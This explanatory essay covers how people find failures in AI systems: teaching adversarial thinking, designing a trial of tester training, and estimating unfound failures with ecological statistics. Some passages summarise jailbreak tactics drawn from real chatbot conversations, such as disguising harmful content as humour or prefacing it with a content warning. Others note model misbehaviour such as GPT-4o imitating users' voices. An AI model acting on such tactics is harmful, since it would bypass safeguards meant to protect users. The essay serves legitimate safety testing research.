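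This division comes from a general theory of intelligence, and Hamman and Hopkinson didn't test whether it fits hackers. But it is useful because someone can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another. A course could teach strategy well without improving the unconventional perspective, the ability testers most need to find novel failures.

In the best-known teaching experiment, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017, *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*) gave students two hours of basic game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. For example, if a shop checks receipts only for refunds above $50, a sensible fraudster will ask for $49. The students took a test before and after the lessons, and became significantly better at anticipating other people's actions.

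This is an encouraging result for two hours of teaching, although people often improve a little just from taking a test twice. The bigger problem is that game theory normally starts with a complete list of each player's possible moves. Schneider points out that in security, working out those moves is a central part of the challenge. A tester looking for a novel failure is trying to find a move that is missing from the list. The split refund case also has no opponent to anticipate.

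The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* has a similar imbalance. It describes strategic thinking as relatively easy to teach and devotes most of a chapter to it, but touches on unconventional perspectives only "in places".

### What students can do already

If the security mindset were a rare gift, most beginners should do badly at tasks that require it. Two studies suggest that they don't.

*Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking* (Young and Krishnamurthi, 2021) describes tasks given to about 120 students on an introductory programming course at Brown University. One task was to fool a plagiarism detector without changing the meaning of a text. Another was to find pairs of YouTube searches for the same thing that gave different kinds of results. One student found that "Donald Trump" brought up videos from news organisations, while "Donald J Trump" brought up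 his official channel. Some of the students' findings surprised the researchers.

The researchers graded a sample of answers and judged the students fairly strong at adversarial thinking, even about systems far beyond their ability to build. But the students rarely connected one task with another. In the three assignments after the plagiarism task, only two of the 74 sampled answers mentioned earlier homework. The students may have used earlier lessons without saying so. For example, many more of them tried strange characters when they later tested how websites handle people's names. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the course caused this.

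Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, watched 15 students spend an hour trying to make a simple adventure game harder to cheat at. Only two had taken a security-related course. Players could pause the game and get a passcode for resuming it later. One student entered the name of a later level as the passcode and skipped to that level. Seven discovered while playing that they could restore their health to any number.

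Thirteen of the 15 students recognised at least one threat, but Jensen and colleagues describe the students' security mindset as "often incomplete and inconsistent". One student considered what would happen if somebody started an enormous number of games, which a good tester would try, but dismissed the problem because there are "no crazy people who will start up like a million".

The researchers had told everyone that players would try to cheat, so the study shows that students can look for threats when warned, but not that they would do so unprompted. Both studies took place at selective universities, with students who had chosen to study computing. Still, the results count against the idea that only a few people have the mindset. They don't settle Schneier's question, because the students could have picked up these habits from video games, older siblings or other courses, and neither study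 compared students who had been taught adversarial thinking with students who hadn't.

### Attackers and defenders in one class

Students also vary a lot, even after the same lessons. Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, studied 75 students on a security course at New York University. Each student wrote a program to control who could read or change a file, then saw everyone else's programs and wrote attacks on them. The researchers ran all 325 valid attacks against all 61 working defences. The least successful attacker got past 23% of the defences and the most successful got past 92%.

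One of the most effective ideas was to open several files at once. Many defences worked only if one file was open at a time, although the defenders had probably never consciously decided this. Attackers who noticed the assumption could break many programs with a single test. In Boden's terms, they found a rule that others were following and dropped it.

Hooshangi and colleagues counted two attacks as different only if they had different results against at least one defence, so rewording alone didn't count. By this measure, 47 of the 68 students with valid attacks got a set of results that no other student got.

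Students who wrote good defences also tended to write good attacks, but the reverse was not necessarily true. The researchers suggest that courses should emphasise defence more. This is plausible, because deciding what a program should allow may make it easier to see what another programmer forgot. But everyone did both tasks in the same order, so the experiment can't show that learning defence made anyone a better attacker, and the good defenders may just have been better programmers.

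### From security classes to AI systems

None of these studies taught people to find failures in AI systems. The closest evidence comes from trials of testing aids such as CheckList, but CheckList's users had the list in front of them the whole time. Finding out whether they had learned anything would have required having them test a different system without the list.

There are reasons to expect some of what security classes teach to carry over to testing AI systems. The student who opened several files at once and the tester who notices a split refund both question an assumption the designers made. Security students also practise on working programs, and Scott and colleagues found that the more successful creativity courses used realistic exercises from the relevant field.

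However, security students usually know what counts as a successful attack. In the file exercise, an attack succeeded if it got past the controls or caused an error. Someone testing a chatbot often has to decide whether what they've found is a failure, and practice at breaking into files may not help with that. Teaching people known attacks might even make their ideas less original, as may have happened to the self-rated experts in the fake-news experiment.

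In Scott and colleagues' review, courses that emphasised identifying problems tended to have larger effects (a correlation of 0.37), while those that relied on expressive activities or on waiting for a flash of insight tended to have smaller ones (−0.27 for each). The researchers compared dozens of features across only 70 studies, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. But they suggest spending less time on free association and more on working out what might be wrong.

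A course for testers could therefore start with transcripts from a shop's chatbot. Participants would list everything its designers seem to have assumed, such as that a customer owns the kettle he is complaining about, or that one refund means one payment. They would then try to make each assumption false and read the full response, even when the chatbot appears to have done well. Such a course might not work, since many creativity courses that seemed just as sensible showed smaller effects under better testing.

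### A trial that would settle it

A convincing trial would randomly assign individual testers to three groups:

- The first group takes the course in finding failures. Six hours over three weeks would match the typical creativity course in the largest review.
- The second group spends the same time learning something useful but different, such as how to write clear bug reports.
- The third group takes no course but gets a one-page checklist to use during the tests.

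Everyone would test one AI system before the training, so that the researchers could account for differences in starting ability, which Jensen and colleagues' results suggest could be large. They would then test several unfamiliar systems straight after the training and several more three months later. If the course uses a shop's bot, the tests should use something else, such as the clinic's scheduling agent. All the groups should have access to the same AI assistants, since testers use them at work.

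The main outcome would be whether a tester finds at least one new kind of failure in the later tests. A panel would decide what counts as new, using the same method as in the proposed comparison of people and machines. The researchers should also count the reports that the panel rejects, because a course might just teach people to report everything. They should record how many tests each person runs, because a course could work by making people more persistent instead of more imaginative. In Hooshangi and colleagues' class, students who submitted more attacks tended to do better.

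The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. For a test score, the usual formula for the size of each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ g²

The first number in the brackets limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the second gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size g.

| Expected effect (g) | Where the figure comes from | People per group |
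|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | Average before correcting for publication bias | 56 |
| 0.30 | Average after correction | 175 |
| 0.11 | Best-designed studies after correction | About 1,300 |

The typical result in Sio and Lortie-Forgues' review came from only 53 people in total, too few even for the most optimistic row. They recommend planning for an effect of about 0.3.

Finding a new kind of failure is a yes-or-no outcome, which carries less information than a score, so the trial would need more people. Suppose 30% of the testers on the bug-report course would find one. If the other course improves people's underlying ability by 0.3 standard deviations, that share should rise to about 41%. The formula for comparing two shares is

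n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.41, each group needs 293 people. If a fifth of them drop out before the later tests, the researchers should start with 367 per group, or about 1,100 in all. If new kinds of failure are rarer, the groups will have to be larger, which is a good reason to give everyone several systems to test.

This is far more people than any one company's red team is likely to have, but a public platform could probably recruit enough, since Crucible had even more users. A smaller trial could measure how many known bugs people find, but that wouldn't show whether they had become better at finding unknown ones.

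If people who took the course find more new failures than those who learned to write bug reports, the course works. The checklist group would help the clinic decide how to spend its money. If people who took the course find no more new failures than people with the checklist, the clinic should hand out the checklist instead and save six hours.

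## Can a creative search be repeated, and can a team tell what it has missed?

If the clinic's one-page checklist leads to a good discovery, the clinic will want it to work again. That could mean that a tester can reproduce the same failure, that another team can use the checklist to find similar failures, or that people keep finding new failures with it for months.

A search can be repeatable in one of these ways but not the others. A script that sends the agent the same message every night is good at reproducing a known failure but will never find a new one. A team that improvises might find something new every week and be unable to explain how. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate scores for how often a failure recurs in independent trials, how different it is from known attacks, and how quickly the search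 finds confirmed failures.

### From one odd answer to a standing test

Suppose the clinic's agent does register the coughing tortoise as an 80-year-old patient. The tester sends the message five more times, and each time the agent suggests a vet. She still can't ignore the first result. If the agent makes the mistake 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in five tries, and a 4% chance that it won't appear in 30.

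Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures a few tries can miss. They sent 5,694 requests from a safety benchmark to two small models, first five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave unsafe responses 7.5% of the time in both runs, so five tries were enough to measure the average rate. But the number of requests that drew at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the requests that drew none in the first run, 16% drew at least one in the longer run.

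Some of these late failures may be false alarms. The automated judge agreed with one of the researchers on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses, and a single wrong verdict in 150 can make a safe request look unsafe. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would flag 14% of safe requests at least once in 150 responses.

Repeating every request 150 times is expensive, so the researchers trained a program to choose which apparently safe requests to try again, based on the wording and meaning of requests that had already failed. The 10% it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B. However, this method also steers testers towards the kinds of failure they already know.

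Once the tester has seen the tortoise twice, she can measure how often the failure happens. Rare failures need a different method. If a harmful response occurs once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary tries will miss it about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a shortcut called importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal numbers to make a less safe version, collect responses from that version, and give each harmful response the weight

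P(response from the original model) ÷ P(response from the altered model)

Suppose 10% of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each of these is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimate for the original is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The researchers can estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples. But the clinic would need access to the model's internals and would need to know which behaviour to make more common, so the method measures failures that somebody has already described.

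The clinic also cares about what happens when thousands of patients use the agent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a much larger number of queries, which works only if later queries resemble the tested ones. If the test included no pet owners, the forecast would be unreliable for cases like the tortoise.

The tester then varies the message. The agent also registers a parrot, and then a boiler that has been coughing since Monday, so the failure isn't specific to animals. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a similar progression on a larger scale. Experts start by improvising tests of a model and gradually standardise them. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on their inputs.

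Somebody also has to decide whether the behaviour is a failure. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company first checks whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, it must decide whether to write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. This step matters most for new kinds of failure. When GPT-4o imitated users' voices, for example, OpenAI decided that the assistant should use only its preset voices, and built a test for departures from them.

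The last step is to automate the test. Open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 had exposed gaps in its protection against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' own. A language model writes DALL-E 3's image requests, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it adequately. OpenAI could then repeat the test quickly and cheaply on later versions.

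### Turning users' tricks into tests

Researchers can also collect tricks from the public in bulk. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) started with two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They read about 200 jailbreak prompts and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched 16,850 prompts for these and new tactics and labelled about 105,000 uses, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. The new tactics included disguising harmful content as humour and putting a content warning before it.

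Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on attacks that another language model wrote by combining randomly chosen tactics with harmful requests. Attacks written by the same method succeeded 71% of the time against a comparison model and 1.7% against the trained model. On a separate collection of jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 66% to 14%, which is probably a better guide to how well the training works on unfamiliar attacks.

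The training data also included harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Leaving them out raised the model's refusal rate on such requests from 1.6% to 54%. A standing test also needs harmless look-alikes. If the clinic tests only whether the agent turns away animals, it may not notice that the agent has also started turning away human patients such as Mr Wolf.

### What gets lost on the way

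Nearly every step of a search leaves out some failures. Jiang and colleagues kept only single messages that a moderation tool had flagged and that drew a response another classifier labelled harmful. Their collection therefore excluded tricks that took more than one message and failures that either classifier missed.

Generating variations can also narrow the test. A thousand variations on the tortoise example may all be about pets, and none about boilers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work.

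The tester's reasoning is also easy to lose. The finished test contains a tortoise but not the guide word that suggested it, "other than", which another tester could use on another system. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to record the prompt, the output, the type of problem, its severity and how they judged the severity. Testers could also record where the idea came from in one more line.

Finally, tests go out of date as models are updated, because a new version may no longer have the failure, or may have it in a form the test doesn't cover. For example, the clinic's agent could pass the tortoise test for years while registering boilers.

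### Would another team find the same things?

A team can repeat a red-teaming exercise only if it knows how the exercise was run. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, mostly run by AI companies, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that they differed in almost every respect. Some had a single round, while others used early results to choose what to test next. The testers were invited experts, crowdworkers, members of the public or language models. Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas testing in two of the exercises reportedly lasted six or seven months.

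The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. One released a full set of 38,961 attacks. None published the complete cost. Secrecy can be justified because a published attack can help attackers, but other teams need more detail than a press release gives to repeat an exercise.

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers, 69 of which dealt with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Two teams that disagree about what hate speech is may list different failures from identical transcripts. Anthropic makes the related complaint that developers test for the same threat in different ways, so their systems are hard to compare.

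Feffer and colleagues wrote a set of questions for organisers about the model version, its safeguards, the team, the time available and the instructions. One question is whether anyone could reconstruct or reproduce the exercise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a team's membership, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change which risks an exercise covers.

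None of the six exercises repeated another, so they can't show how similar two teams' findings would be. Studies of people given the same instructions have had mixed results. In the CheckList trial, people given the same headings together covered most of the researchers' own tests of one type, but in the file-access exercise most students got results that no other student did. A list of headings probably makes people's findings more alike than an open instruction to break something does.

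Suppose one team finds 30 failures in the clinic's agent, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 42 different failures, 29% of which both teams found. This low overlap would worry someone who wants a dependable inspection, because the result depends heavily on who does it, but it would please someone who wants to discover as much as possible, because the second team added 12 failures to the first team's 30.

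### What bug bounties show about crowds

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 public bounty programmes run by software companies on the platform HackerOne. They found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme.

Their model starts with a certain first discovery and multiplies the probability by a constant β, which is less than 1, for each further bug. The expected total for one person is then

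1 + β + β² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − β)

If β is 0.8, a researcher finds five bugs on average, however long they continue. But a programme with twice as many researchers tended to find more than twice as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the theory that each person brings different skills and a different mindset, and so tests the software under different conditions.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a crowd to keep finding new failures, but the researchers didn't assign people to programmes at random. Large products may attract more people and also contain more bugs, which would produce the same pattern even if everybody thought alike.

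The rate of discovery also fell, roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme following this pattern would get a quarter as many discoveries in its 32nd week as in its first. Researchers also left for newly launched programmes, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the software was running out of bugs. Maillart and colleagues therefore recommend that organisers keep bringing in new people. A clinic whose testers have stopped finding anything could bring in new testers before concluding that its agent is safe.

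### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each test input as an insect and the behaviour it triggers as the insect's species. Its main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample contain almost all the available information about the species missing from it.

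Suppose the clinic's testers have recorded 200 successful attacks and sorted them into 40 techniques. Twelve of the techniques appear once and six appear twice. Let n be the number of findings, f₁ the number of techniques seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding uses a new technique is

f₁ ÷ n = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

This works because each finding can be compared with the other 199 as if it were the next one found. For 12 of the findings, the technique appears in none of the others, so 6% would have been new. If the search continues in the same way, the next finding should have about a 6% chance of using a new technique.

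The 6% refers to findings rather than attempts, so if one attempt in 50 succeeds, the team should expect to make about 830 more attempts before it sees a new technique.

Another formula, Chao1, estimates how many techniques exist in total. With S techniques seen so far, it gives

S + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 40 + 144 ÷ 12 = 52

(The version Böhme uses multiplies the second term by (n − 1) ÷ n, which makes almost no difference here.) The reason for the formula is easiest to see if findings arrive independently and technique i turns up λᵢ times on average. The expected numbers of techniques seen zero times, once and twice are then

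Σ e^(−λᵢ), Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and Σ ½λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most twice the product of the other two. The number of unseen techniques should therefore be at least f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂). It should equal this value when every technique is equally easy to find, and exceed it when some are harder to find than others. So the testers should expect at least 52 techniques.

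Even this minimum is uncertain in a small collection. The estimate would have been 57 if one of the techniques seen twice had turned up only once, and 49 if one of those seen once had turned up twice.

With two teams, the clinic can use capture–recapture, a method for counting animals. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 failures, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures, its 24 must be 40% of the total, so there are

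30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

The teams have found 42 kinds between them, which leaves an estimated 18 still to find. A measure such as Attack Diversity Retention can show that attacks are becoming more alike, but it can't estimate how many kinds are missing.

### Do the estimates work?

Böhme tested the ecologists' formulas with AFL, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software. In the first 12 hours of one run, AFL sent 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library and discovered 4,944 paths through the code, including 447 that only one input had followed. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would follow a new path was seven in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million, and someone watching could reasonably have stopped the run.

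The estimate of the total number of paths was less accurate. Böhme's figures for the first 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370, of which AFL had found 78%. After a week, the estimate was 5,408, and AFL had found nearly all of them. If the later estimate is right, AFL had already found 91% of the paths after 12 hours, and the earlier estimate was about 18% too high, even though the formula should have given a minimum.

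This is probably because AFL's earlier discoveries influence what it tries next, so its inputs aren't an independent random sample. Red teams do the same whenever they follow up a success. Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, but AFL can send millions of inputs in a day, whereas a red team may have only 200 findings.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) also applies these methods to language models. It estimates how much a model knows but hasn't yet shown, using a smoothed version of Good–Turing because the original estimates vary too much. It does not estimate how many failures remain unseen.

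For failures, the closest evidence comes from Pitre, Hou and colleagues' *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They collected 3,211 failed debates between groups of AI agents and sorted what went wrong into six broad categories and 26 detailed ones. They then checked how many of these categories they would have found in smaller random samples.

| Failed debates in the sample | Broad categories found | Detailed categories found |
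|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.2% |

A team would still have been finding new details after 500 debates, but it could have stopped after 50 if it had looked only at the broad categories.

The full collection contains 100% of the categories by definition, because the researchers built the list from it. Only one detailed category, sycophancy, appeared in exactly one debate, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new category in the next failed debate would be about 0.03%. But when Pitre and colleagues asked people to describe the errors in 200 failed debates without seeing the list, 6.6% of the errors described didn't fit any detailed category.

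One reason may be that the researchers told the model consolidating the categories not to keep tiny, one-off labels. That is sensible for a readable list, but Good–Turing and Chao1 use those labels to estimate how much is still unfound, so dropping them makes the search look almost complete.

### Easy failures and shared habits

Capture–recapture works only if the second team is no more likely to find the failures the first team found than the ones the first team missed. In practice, some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose the clinic's agent has 50 easy failures, each of which a team has a 60% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. On average, each team finds 31 failures, and 18 of them are the same. The formula estimates the total as 31 × 31 ÷ 18, or about 53, when the real number is 100. Both teams have found mostly easy failures, so their large overlap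 makes the search look nearly complete.

Shared habits have the same effect. Feffer and colleagues describe crowdworkers who kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Two such teams would have similar lists, so the formula would give a low estimate of how many failures both had missed. In the extreme case, a company that ran the same program twice and got the same 30 failures each time would estimate that there are exactly 30 in total.

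Using different programs may not help if they rely on the same model. Pitre and colleagues found that agents built on one model had more trouble correcting mistakes than mixed groups did, which suggests that the same-model agents shared blind spots. Teams can also be too different. If one tests only bookings and the other only cancellations, they will find almost none of the same failures, and the estimate will be far too high.

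Good–Turing doesn't require all techniques to be equally common, but it provides less information. The clinic's 6% could belong to one fairly common technique that the testers were unlucky to miss, or to 600 techniques that each account for 0.01% of findings. The estimate doesn't measure harm either, and one of those 600 techniques might produce the most harmful failure.

### The count depends on the sorting

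The same 200 findings can give almost any answer, depending on how the clinic sorts them:

| What counts as a different kind | Kinds seen | Seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in wording | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| A different technique | 40 | 12 | 6% |
| A different type of harm | 5 | 0 | 0% |

None of these rules is wrong, but they measure different things. The clinic should choose one before it counts, because a team that wants more money will be tempted to use the first row, and a team that wants to end the search will be tempted to use the last.

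Even with a fixed rule for counting kinds of attack, larger collections contain more kinds. Jiang and colleagues found 5,688 clusters of tactics in 16,854 prompts from real conversations, and 162 clusters in 400 prompts from PAIR, an automated attacker. That is about 34 clusters per 100 prompts from people and 41 per 100 from PAIR. These ratios aren't a fair comparison either, because new clusters become rarer as a collection grows.

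The best way to sort failures may become clear only after testing has begun. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues failures that at first went unnoticed in a working AI agent. The catalogue initially sorted them by the job or file that had failed, but the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated places, so it was reorganised by how each error had avoided detection. This gave five classes, and the last nine incidents all fitted them. Nine incidents are too few to rule out a sixth class, though. Even if 28% of incidents belonged to one, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in nine.

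### Failures that never enter the count

All of these formulas start from recorded failures. Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can generate and problems that his tools can detect. If the library decodes a photograph with the colours reversed but doesn't crash, a crash detector won't record the error, so a low estimated risk of crashes doesn't show that the library decodes colours correctly.

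The catalogue in *When Errors Become Narratives* has the same limitation. It includes only failures that somebody noticed and finished investigating, so it misses any that are still silent, a problem its compilers call "surviving-silence bias". More data of the same kind won't correct it. A judge that looks for wrong bookings will pass the clinic's routine check-ups even if the testers run two million conversations instead of 200, and the number of these hidden failures won't affect the estimates.

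The clinic can estimate some of the failures the judge misses by having two people independently read the same 500 conversations that the judge passed. If one finds ten failures, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists, the capture–recapture method gives an estimate of 20 in all, six of which both readers missed. But neither reader is likely to notice that the urgent slots have gone, because no single conversation shows it.
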